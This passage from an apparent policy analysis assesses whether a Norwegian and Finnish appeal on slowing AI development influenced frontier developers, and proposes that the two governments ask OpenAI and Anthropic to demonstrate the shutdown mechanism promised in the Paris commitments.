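The Call has had one visible effect. The Paris signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, named it among the efforts that had helped prepare for their own cooperation. This is decent evidence that other governments noticed the Call, but weak evidence that it influenced the companies. The Paris text also names several other initiatives, including the promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024. The heads of several frontier developers had been calling for slower development before 21 September, and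 the Finnish press release cites their warnings as part of the reason for acting. The timing suggests that Norway and Finland were responding to the companies.

No developer has publicly tied a delayed release or a new safeguard to the Norwegian and Finnish appeal or to Singapore's speech. Finland and Norway can use the Paris promises to look for such an effect, because they signed the same document as OpenAI and Anthropic. They could ask both companies to show how the promised shutdown mechanism works on their newest agents, and publish any replies.
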